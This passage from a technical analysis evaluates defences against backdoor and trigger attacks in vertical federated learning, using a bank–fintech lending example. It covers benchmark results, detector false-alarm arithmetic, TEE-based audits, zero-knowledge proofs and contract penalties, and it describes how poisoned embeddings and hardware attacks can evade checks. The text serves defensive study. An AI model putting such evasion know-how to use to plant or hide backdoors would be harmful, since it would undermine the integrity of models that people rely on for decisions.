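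The next table shows results for KUHAR and Vehicle, the two natural datasets with only two parties, averaged over all nine attacks and all target classes. Utility recovery is an F1 score, like the main-task score, but calculated on attacked records. If a defence restored the right predictions, both scores would be high and about equal.

| Defence (all figures in %) | KUHAR, main task | KUHAR, ASR | KUHAR, recovery | Vehicle, main task | Vehicle, ASR | Vehicle, recovery |
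|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.81 | 20.48 | 27.20 | 83.70 | 73.68 | 35.66 |
| VFLIP | 0.31 | 6.18 | 0.32 | 22.44 | 33.62 | 21.30 |
| VFLMonitor | 26.17 | 7.11 | 16.18 | 62.52 | 29.03 | 31.79 |
| UBD | 50.58 | 21.50 | 28.45 | 83.13 | 72.05 | 31.56 |
| GBD | 59.98 | 15.23 | 26.01 | 81.10 | 37.61 | 32.06 |
| Gradient pruning | 58.87 | 20.11 | 27.32 | 84.69 | 67.31 | 39.68 |
| Gradient noise | 40.94 | 15.68 | 22.16 | 82.71 | 57.22 | 53.69 |
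| Embedding normalisation | 57.53 | 13.58 | 37.15 | 84.66 | 73.75 | 42.50 |
| Embedding dropping | 26.96 | 17.17 | 17.92 | 84.57 | 75.41 | 41.99 |

On KUHAR, VFLIP brought the ASR close to 5.56%, the score of a trigger with no effect, but it also made the model useless, with a main-task score of 0.31%. A model that predicted the same class for every record would also have an ASR of 5.56%, averaged over the 18 target classes, and would have a main-task score of about 0.6% if the classes were equally common. The defended model was therefore probably predicting the same class for nearly every record.

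The same explanation would fit an odd result on Satellite, where VFLIP reduced the ASR to below 10% for three of the four classes but increased it for the most common one. A model that nearly always predicted the most common class would produce this pattern, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as uneven protection.

VFLIP failed less badly in other researchers' tests. On Bank Marketing, Shui and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy from 82–84% to 69–73%. BVBench applied settings chosen for photographs to very different data, and its parties' features may also have too little in common for reconstruction to work. The published results don't show which mattered more.

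On Vehicle, VFLMonitor reduced the ASR from 73.68% to 29.03%, but the recovery score of 31.79% was lower than with no defence. The reduced ASR was also below the 33.33% for a trigger with no effect. The defence was probably moving some records out of the target class even when that class was correct.

NUS-WIDE has two classes and tabular data, like a loan model, but five parties. Several defences did much better there:

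| Defence on NUS-WIDE | Main-task score | ASR | Utility recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.08% | 82.80% | 49.36% |
| VFLMonitor | 76.74% | 60.11% | 73.24% |
| Gradient noise | 75.93% | 54.42% | 71.56% |
| Embedding normalisation | 76.73% | 54.02% | 68.31% |
| GBD | 74.02% | 71.76% | 47.85% |
| VFLIP | 41.94% | 50.00% | 41.94% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defence restores correct predictions, which holds across the five datasets as a whole. On NUS-WIDE, however, VFLMonitor's recovery score came within four points of its main-task score, and gradient noise's came within five. NUS-WIDE has two classes, which helps because blocking the wrong answer leaves only the right one. Its five parties may also help, because a false embedding can conflict with four others. A bank with one partner would benefit from having two classes, but not from having several other embeddings to compare.

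Zhao and colleagues also see a "clear advantage" for defences designed for VFL. The ASR results support this, since one of these defences had the lowest ASR on every dataset, with a tie on PTB-XL. But general defences had the best recovery on three of the five datasets. A bank that judged defences by ASR alone could choose VFLIP over embedding normalisation on KUHAR and end up with a model that no longer works.

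None of the eight defences gave much protection against several attackers who wanted the same prediction. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to its level without a defence.

### Thresholds and clean references

These failures are compatible with the earlier finding that the largest number in an embedding separates effective attacks almost perfectly from honest behaviour. That finding came from comparing embeddings already known to be false with ones known to be clean, whereas a defence has to set a threshold in advance. Several defences in the benchmark also don't use the size of the embedding at all. Zhao and colleagues didn't turn their measure into a defence, so its effect on ordinary predictions is unknown. A simple size limit might well do better than VFLIP against the nine existing attacks, at least until attackers adapted to it.

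To set a threshold for flagging embeddings, the bank needs to know what honest ones look like, but the fintech firm supplies all the examples. Suppose the largest number in an honest embedding never exceeds 3, and the firm writes a 9 into 2% of its training embeddings. If the bank flags any embedding whose largest number is above the 99th percentile in the training data, its threshold is 9, so it won't flag a trigger of 9.

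For this reason, Zhao and colleagues consider all the VFL-specific defences they reviewed impractical, because each relies, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings. This criticism is a little too strong for VFLIP, which Cho and colleagues deliberately train on data that may contain triggers. VFLIP needs the honest relationships between parties to dominate the training data. That condition is easier to meet than obtaining embeddings certified as clean, but the bank still can't confirm it by looking at the embeddings alone.

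### False alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of embeddings that are false, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest embeddings it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

πd / ( πd + (1 − π)f )

Suppose the firm falsifies 10 of 10,000 applications:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
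|---|---|---|---|
| d = 99%, f = 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| d = 99%, f = 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| d = 29%, f = 20% | 3 | 1,998 | 0.1% |

The last row is close to how existing detectors performed against VeFIT. Huang and colleagues tested VFLIP and two other detectors, VFedAD and P-GAN, on four datasets with half the embeddings altered. On average, the detectors caught 29.28% of the altered embeddings, and 52.53% of their alarms were correct, compared with the 50% expected from flagging embeddings at random. The published averages imply that the detectors also flagged roughly 19% to 26% of the honest embeddings.

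Huang and colleagues attribute the detectors' failure to the fact that the attacker behaved honestly during training. The detectors are built to detect the statistical disturbance that long-term poisoning causes, and VeFIT does not cause such a disturbance.

A bank can learn more from the number of alarms than from any single alarm. With the detector in the second row, an honest firm would cause about 100 alarms in 10,000 applications, and chance would often move the count by 10 or so. The bank couldn't distinguish ten false embeddings from that variation, but it would probably notice a hundred, which would nearly double the count. Screening is therefore better at exposing a firm that cheats often than one that cheats only to help a few applicants.

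Each false alarm also affects a real customer, who may have to wait or be refused. The customers most at risk are those like customer 103 in the invented table, whose embedding is genuine but conflicts with the bank's own data. If the bank replaces that embedding with a reconstruction, it removes the evidence that would have supported the application.

### What a guarantee would require

In a simple system, clipping can guarantee that the firm can't change some decisions. In the earlier example, the bank's contributions are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and the firm's are clipped to between −2 and 2. If the bank's contribution is below −2 or above 2, as it is for a third of applicants, nothing the firm sends can change the decision. This also prevents an honest firm from correcting the bank's mistakes for those applicants. The guarantee requires a top model with one layer, or a proven limit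 on how steeply a deeper model's output can change with the embedding.

Ranking embeddings by how unusual they are can guarantee a limit on false alarms. If the bank has a set of clean embeddings, and a new honest embedding comes from the same distribution, the new one has about a 1% chance of ranking among the most unusual 1%, whatever the distribution's shape. The guarantee doesn't cover how many attacks the bank will catch. ProtoGuard-SL also uses this kind of ranking, but it compares possibly poisoned records with one another, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Shui and colleagues write that they can guarantee security "under certain constraints", but they don't list the constraints or give a proof, and the guarantee they describe concerns leaks of private information, not backdoors.

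It is harder to guarantee that the bank can recover the right prediction. *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* cites *CoPur* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), whose title describes a "certifiably robust" method of purifying features. Full recovery can be guaranteed only if the honest parties' data contain enough information to replace what the attacker withheld or falsified. With one bank and one supplier, those data can easily be insufficient.

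Suppose two applicants have identical records at the bank, but the first has large savings with the fintech firm and will repay, while the second has no savings there and won't. If the firm sends the first applicant's embedding for both, the bank receives the same numbers twice, and the second applicant's embedding looks genuine because it is a copy of a genuine one. Any rule that depends only on the embeddings must treat the two applicants alike, so it either approves the one who won't repay or turns away the one who will. More sensitive screening can't solve this, so the bank needs evidence of how the firm produced the embedding.

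## Verifying that the passive party ran the agreed computation

An embedding copied from another customer looks normal, but it isn't what the agreed bottom model would produce from the applicant's own data. If the bank could have the calculation repeated, it would get a different result and know something was wrong.

Repeating the calculation checks whether an embedding equals the one correct result for that customer, while screening measures how unusual the embedding is. An unusual but honest embedding therefore passes verification. However, the bank may not have access to the data or the bottom model it needs to repeat the calculation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) names trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs among the ways around this.

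### Recomputing a secret sample

VeFIA, the audit that Huang and colleagues designed to counter VeFIT, uses a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose program and data the machine's owner can't read or alter. The TEE sits in the fintech firm's own machine, so the raw customer data never leave the firm. The bank uses *remote attestation*, a check carried out over the network, to confirm which program is running inside. The audit then works as follows:

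1. Before the two firms match their customers, the TEE computes a hash of the fintech firm's data and encrypts it so that the firm can't change it.
2. After training, the firm puts the first layers of its bottom model in the TEE and sends the remaining layers to an outside coordinator.
3. The bank secretly sends the TEE the identifiers of some test customers. If the model is accurate enough on them, the TEE stores a hash of its weights.
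4. Once the model is in use, the firm computes every embedding on its ordinary hardware and sends it to the bank.
5. Meanwhile, the bank secretly sends the TEE a random selection of the same customers' identifiers. The TEE checks the hashes and runs the first layers, and the coordinator runs the rest.
6. The bank compares the two sets of embeddings. A mismatch is evidence of tampering.

Huang and colleagues split the model because programs can run six to seven times slower inside a TEE. The first layers stay in the TEE because their output reveals the most about the customer. On the credit card data, the TEE ran one layer of the bottom model and the coordinator ran two.

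In the tests, VeFIA flagged every altered embedding it checked and no honest ones, even when it checked half of all embeddings. The statistical detectors did much worse. Rounding could cause false alarms, because a TEE and a graphics processor can round the same calculation differently. The bank could allow for this with a small tolerance. If each of sixteen numbers may differ by a millionth and every weight is 1, the firm can move the total by at most 0.000016.

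### How many checks the bank needs

Suppose the firm falsifies a share *K* of its embeddings and the bank checks *n* of them at random. Each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *K*, so

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − K)ⁿ

Huang and colleagues report that VeFIA detects tampering with 99.99% probability when *K* exceeds 5.4%. By this formula, the bank would need 166 checks, because 0.946¹⁶⁶ is just under 0.0001. It would need almost the same number for ten thousand applications as for a million.

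Their own formula assumes that the bank checks a share *W* of a batch of *N* embeddings and never checks the same one twice. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, it is

1 − C(N − KN, WN) / C(N, WN)

The two formulas nearly agree when *W* is small, but the second gives a higher chance of detection when *W* is large. On the bank marketing data, where VeFIA checked about a third of the batch, 99.99% detection requires 22 false embeddings by the second formula and 27 by the simpler one.

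The 5.4% figure is an average of four very different results:

| Dataset | Embeddings in batch | Share checked | Number checked | *K* needed for 99.99% detection, calculated | *K* needed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | about 7,557 | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Credit card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | about 67,553 | 0.0112% | 0.0104% |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | about 74 | 11.69% | 10.40% |
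| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | about 53 | 16.15% | 11.21% |

The bottom models for the financial data are small, so the TEE can check a large share of the requests. For images it can check only a few dozen, so the passive party could falsify a tenth of its embeddings before detection became nearly certain.

If every check is accurate, the formula gives the exact probability that a random sample will catch at least one falsified embedding. The lower measured values are therefore not evidence that VeFIA does better than theory requires, although Huang and colleagues present them that way. With 53 checks and 11.21% of the embeddings falsified, the probability of detection is about 99.8%, so a bank that wants 99.99% should use the calculated column.

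### One false embedding

A firm that wants to help a single applicant needs to falsify only one embedding. The chance of catching it equals the share of embeddings the bank checks, which was 39.6% for the card payments and 0.35% for CIFAR-10. If the bank checks 166 of 10,000 applications, the chance is 1.66%. If the firm falsifies ten embeddings, the chance of catching at least one of them is about 15%. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false embedding, the bank would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000.

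Huang and colleagues accept this limit because they designed VeFIA for card payments, where the bank can't wait for every check. A bank deciding on loans usually has time to wait. At the speeds they measured on the two financial datasets, checking every embedding would take roughly 2.5 to 3 times as long as the ordinary calculation. That delay would be trivial for most loan applications, and a complete check would catch even a single fraud.

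If the bank checks only a sample of customers, the firm must not learn which ones before it sends their embeddings. VeFIA hides the identifiers inside the TEE, but the firm runs the machine that stores the records and might be able to see which ones the TEE reads. It could then answer honestly for those customers and cheat on the others. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking language models that run on other people's computers, draws its sample only after the other side has committed to its results. The bank could do the same by waiting for all the embeddings before it sends the TEE any identifiers, though the audit would then finish later.

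### What the audit costs

Huang and colleagues report an overhead of 0.56% for VeFIA, which is the average difference in running time between the firm's ordinary calculation and the audit that runs alongside it. They choose the share of embeddings to check so that the two finish together, so the difference is close to zero by design. The figure doesn't count the extra hardware, which runs for as long as the firm's own. They also assume a communication time of one second between the firm and the coordinator instead of measuring it.

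The audit creates a privacy risk as well. The coordinator receives the output of the bottom model's first layers, from which it might reconstruct customer data. To reduce the risk, Huang and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × I(x; z)

Here I(x; z) is the estimated mutual information between the customer's data *x* and the output *z* that the coordinator sees, and λ is the weight on privacy. On the credit card data, four reconstruction attacks matched 12% to 16% of the original records without this training and 3% to 5% with it. Across the four datasets, the training reduced the attacks' success by an average of 72.9% and lowered the joint model's accuracy by 0.51 percentage points. The audit itself introduces the risk of these attacks by outsourcing layers, so the training does not make the firm's data safer than they would be without an audit.

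The privacy results depend more on these tests than on the accompanying theorem. The theorem gives a minimum reconstruction error that shrinks as mutual information grows, but its proof assumes that the calculation from *x* to *z* adds no randomness. For continuous data, the mutual information is then infinite and the guaranteed minimum error is zero, so a stronger attack than the four tested could recover more.

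For a bottom model with three small layers, the bank and the firm might do better to run all of it in the TEE. This would be slower, but no outsider would receive the intermediate output.

### What a passed check leaves open

A passed check shows that the embedding matches the registered data and the registered model. How much this protects the bank depends on how the firm cheats:

| What the firm did | Would checking that record expose it? |
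|---|---|
| Wrote a trigger into the embedding, or sent another customer's embedding | Yes |
| Altered the data or the bottom model after registration | Yes |
| Registered a false deposit | No |
| Trained the bottom model to react to a trigger that is in the applicant's registered data | No |

VILLAIN and other attacks that write a trigger into the embedding would therefore fail on any record the bank checks, even though the top model has already learned the backdoor. A trigger in the registered data would still work. The accuracy test in step 3 wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because predictions on records without the trigger barely change.

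Huang and colleagues argue that a firm can't usefully falsify its data before registration. It doesn't yet know which records will be used for training and which for inference, and bad data would lower the model's accuracy, so the bank might refuse to work with the firm. The argument is reasonable against widespread falsification but weak against a few false records, which would hardly affect accuracy.

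Registration is also harder in a live system than in the tests, which used fixed datasets. A customer's deposit changes from week to week, so a hash made before training won't match today's balance. The firm would have to register new values regularly, and each update would give it another chance to enter a false one. The TEE could record when each value changed, which might help the bank spot a deposit that rose just before an application and fell afterwards.

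The audit could be extended to training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar scheme for companies that fine-tune models on behalf of clients. The company records hashes at set points during training and inference, and the client recomputes selected parts in a TEE. In a vertical system, this could expose a firm that replaced gradients or wrote triggers into its training embeddings. It would also make data triggers harder to plant, because the firm would have to commit to its data before it received any gradients that could reveal labels. But a firm that already knew a few customers had repaid could still add a trigger to their records beforehand.

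### Trusting the hardware and the coordinator

In VeFIA, the party being checked hosts the trusted execution environment (TEE) used to check it. Huang and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a chip's timing or memory traffic. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's TEE, explains that the design relies on whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware.

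That trust has been harder to justify since 2025, when researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both use a device that the attacker installs between the memory modules and their slots. This is harder to do in a guarded data centre, but a fintech firm that owns the machine can install one. If the firm then extracted the keys that identify the TEE, it might be able to pass off a false result as a trusted one.

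The consumer version of Intel's TEE resisted this kind of attack. Huang and colleagues built their prototype on a consumer processor, but they suggest server processors for larger models. The bank could ask for the TEE to be in an independent data centre, but the firm would then have to send its customer data there, even if encrypted.

The audit also depends on the coordinator, which Huang and colleagues assume is honest and doesn't collude with either party. A coordinator that colluded with the fintech firm could return an embedding that matched the false one. Huang and colleagues suggest comparing answers from several independent coordinators, so that a single honest one could reveal a discrepancy, but they haven't built or tested this version.

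### Proofs without trusted hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the bank verify the calculation without a TEE or a coordinator. The firm first publishes a *commitment* to its data and bottom model, a short fingerprint that reveals neither but prevents the firm from changing them later. With each embedding, the firm sends a proof that the committed model produced it from the committed data, and the bank checks that proof. *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models* (2020) used such proofs to check each party's local calculations, even if all but one of the parties collude.

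Producing the proof is the slow part. The firm has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and prove every step, including all the intermediate values. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured 147.7 seconds to prove a small language model's calculation on 64 tokens (short pieces of text), while the calculation itself took 0.095 seconds. Their method, which proves parts of the model in parallel, was up to 6.84 times faster. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters takes nearly 15 minutes.

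Bottom models for customer records are far smaller. In tests by *Bionetta* (2025) on a network with two million parameters, the time per proof depended heavily on the software:

| Proof system | Time to produce one proof |
|---|---|
| Bionetta | 3.05 seconds |
| zkCNN | 3.45 seconds |
| zkml | 1,100 seconds |
| EZKL | 1,310 seconds |

Bionetta's time is for a model with public weights, which wouldn't suit the fintech firm because the bank could use them to reconstruct customer data. zkCNN keeps the weights private, but in its usual setting the other side knows the input. The firm has to hide both the weights and the input, so these times are only a rough guide.

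At 3.45 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 loan applications would take under ten hours on one machine. They would also expose a single false embedding, which checking a small sample could miss. Proofs for the 170,589 card transactions would take almost seven days, and each customer would have to wait at the till for theirs. Image models take longer. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that zkCNN takes 88.3 seconds to prove one calculation by VGG16, the type of network VeFIA used on CIFAR-10. Proving all 15,000 images one after another would take about 15 days.

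Huang and colleagues rule out zero-knowledge proofs as too slow, citing systems that verify training in horizontal federated learning. Such proofs are too slow for card payments, but a lender with a small model and a day to decide could reasonably consider them.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes how a data provider can prove that its committed data were the input to a particular calculation. The proof requires trust in cryptography instead of hardware. Like VeFIA, however, it does not establish that the data are true, so a provider could commit to an invented deposit and produce an equally valid proof.

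### Audit under a contract

The bank's contract with the fintech firm could let an independent auditor, bound by confidentiality, look for invented deposits in account statements that the bank isn't allowed to see. If the auditor chose customers at random, the same sampling arithmetic would apply, but a person would have to do each check, instead of a computer doing it in a fraction of a second. Huang and colleagues don't estimate what this would cost.

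The contract also determines what happens when a check fails. Huang and colleagues suggest penalties and the return of fees. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) similarly treats detection as grounds for a ban or a claim under the contract, but it concerns participants who misuse a shared model to extract private information.

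How large the penalty must be depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a false embedding earns the firm *g* if nobody notices and costs it a penalty *L* if the bank catches it, which happens with probability *c*. Cheating loses money on average when

L > g × (1 − c) / c

With 166 checks among 10,000 applications, *c* is 1.66% for a single fraud, so the penalty must be more than 59 times the gain. If the bank checks 39.6% of the embeddings, a penalty of just over 1.5 times the gain is enough. A small sample might therefore deter a firm that would lose a valuable long-term contract, but it would do little to deter one that expected to leave the partnership soon.
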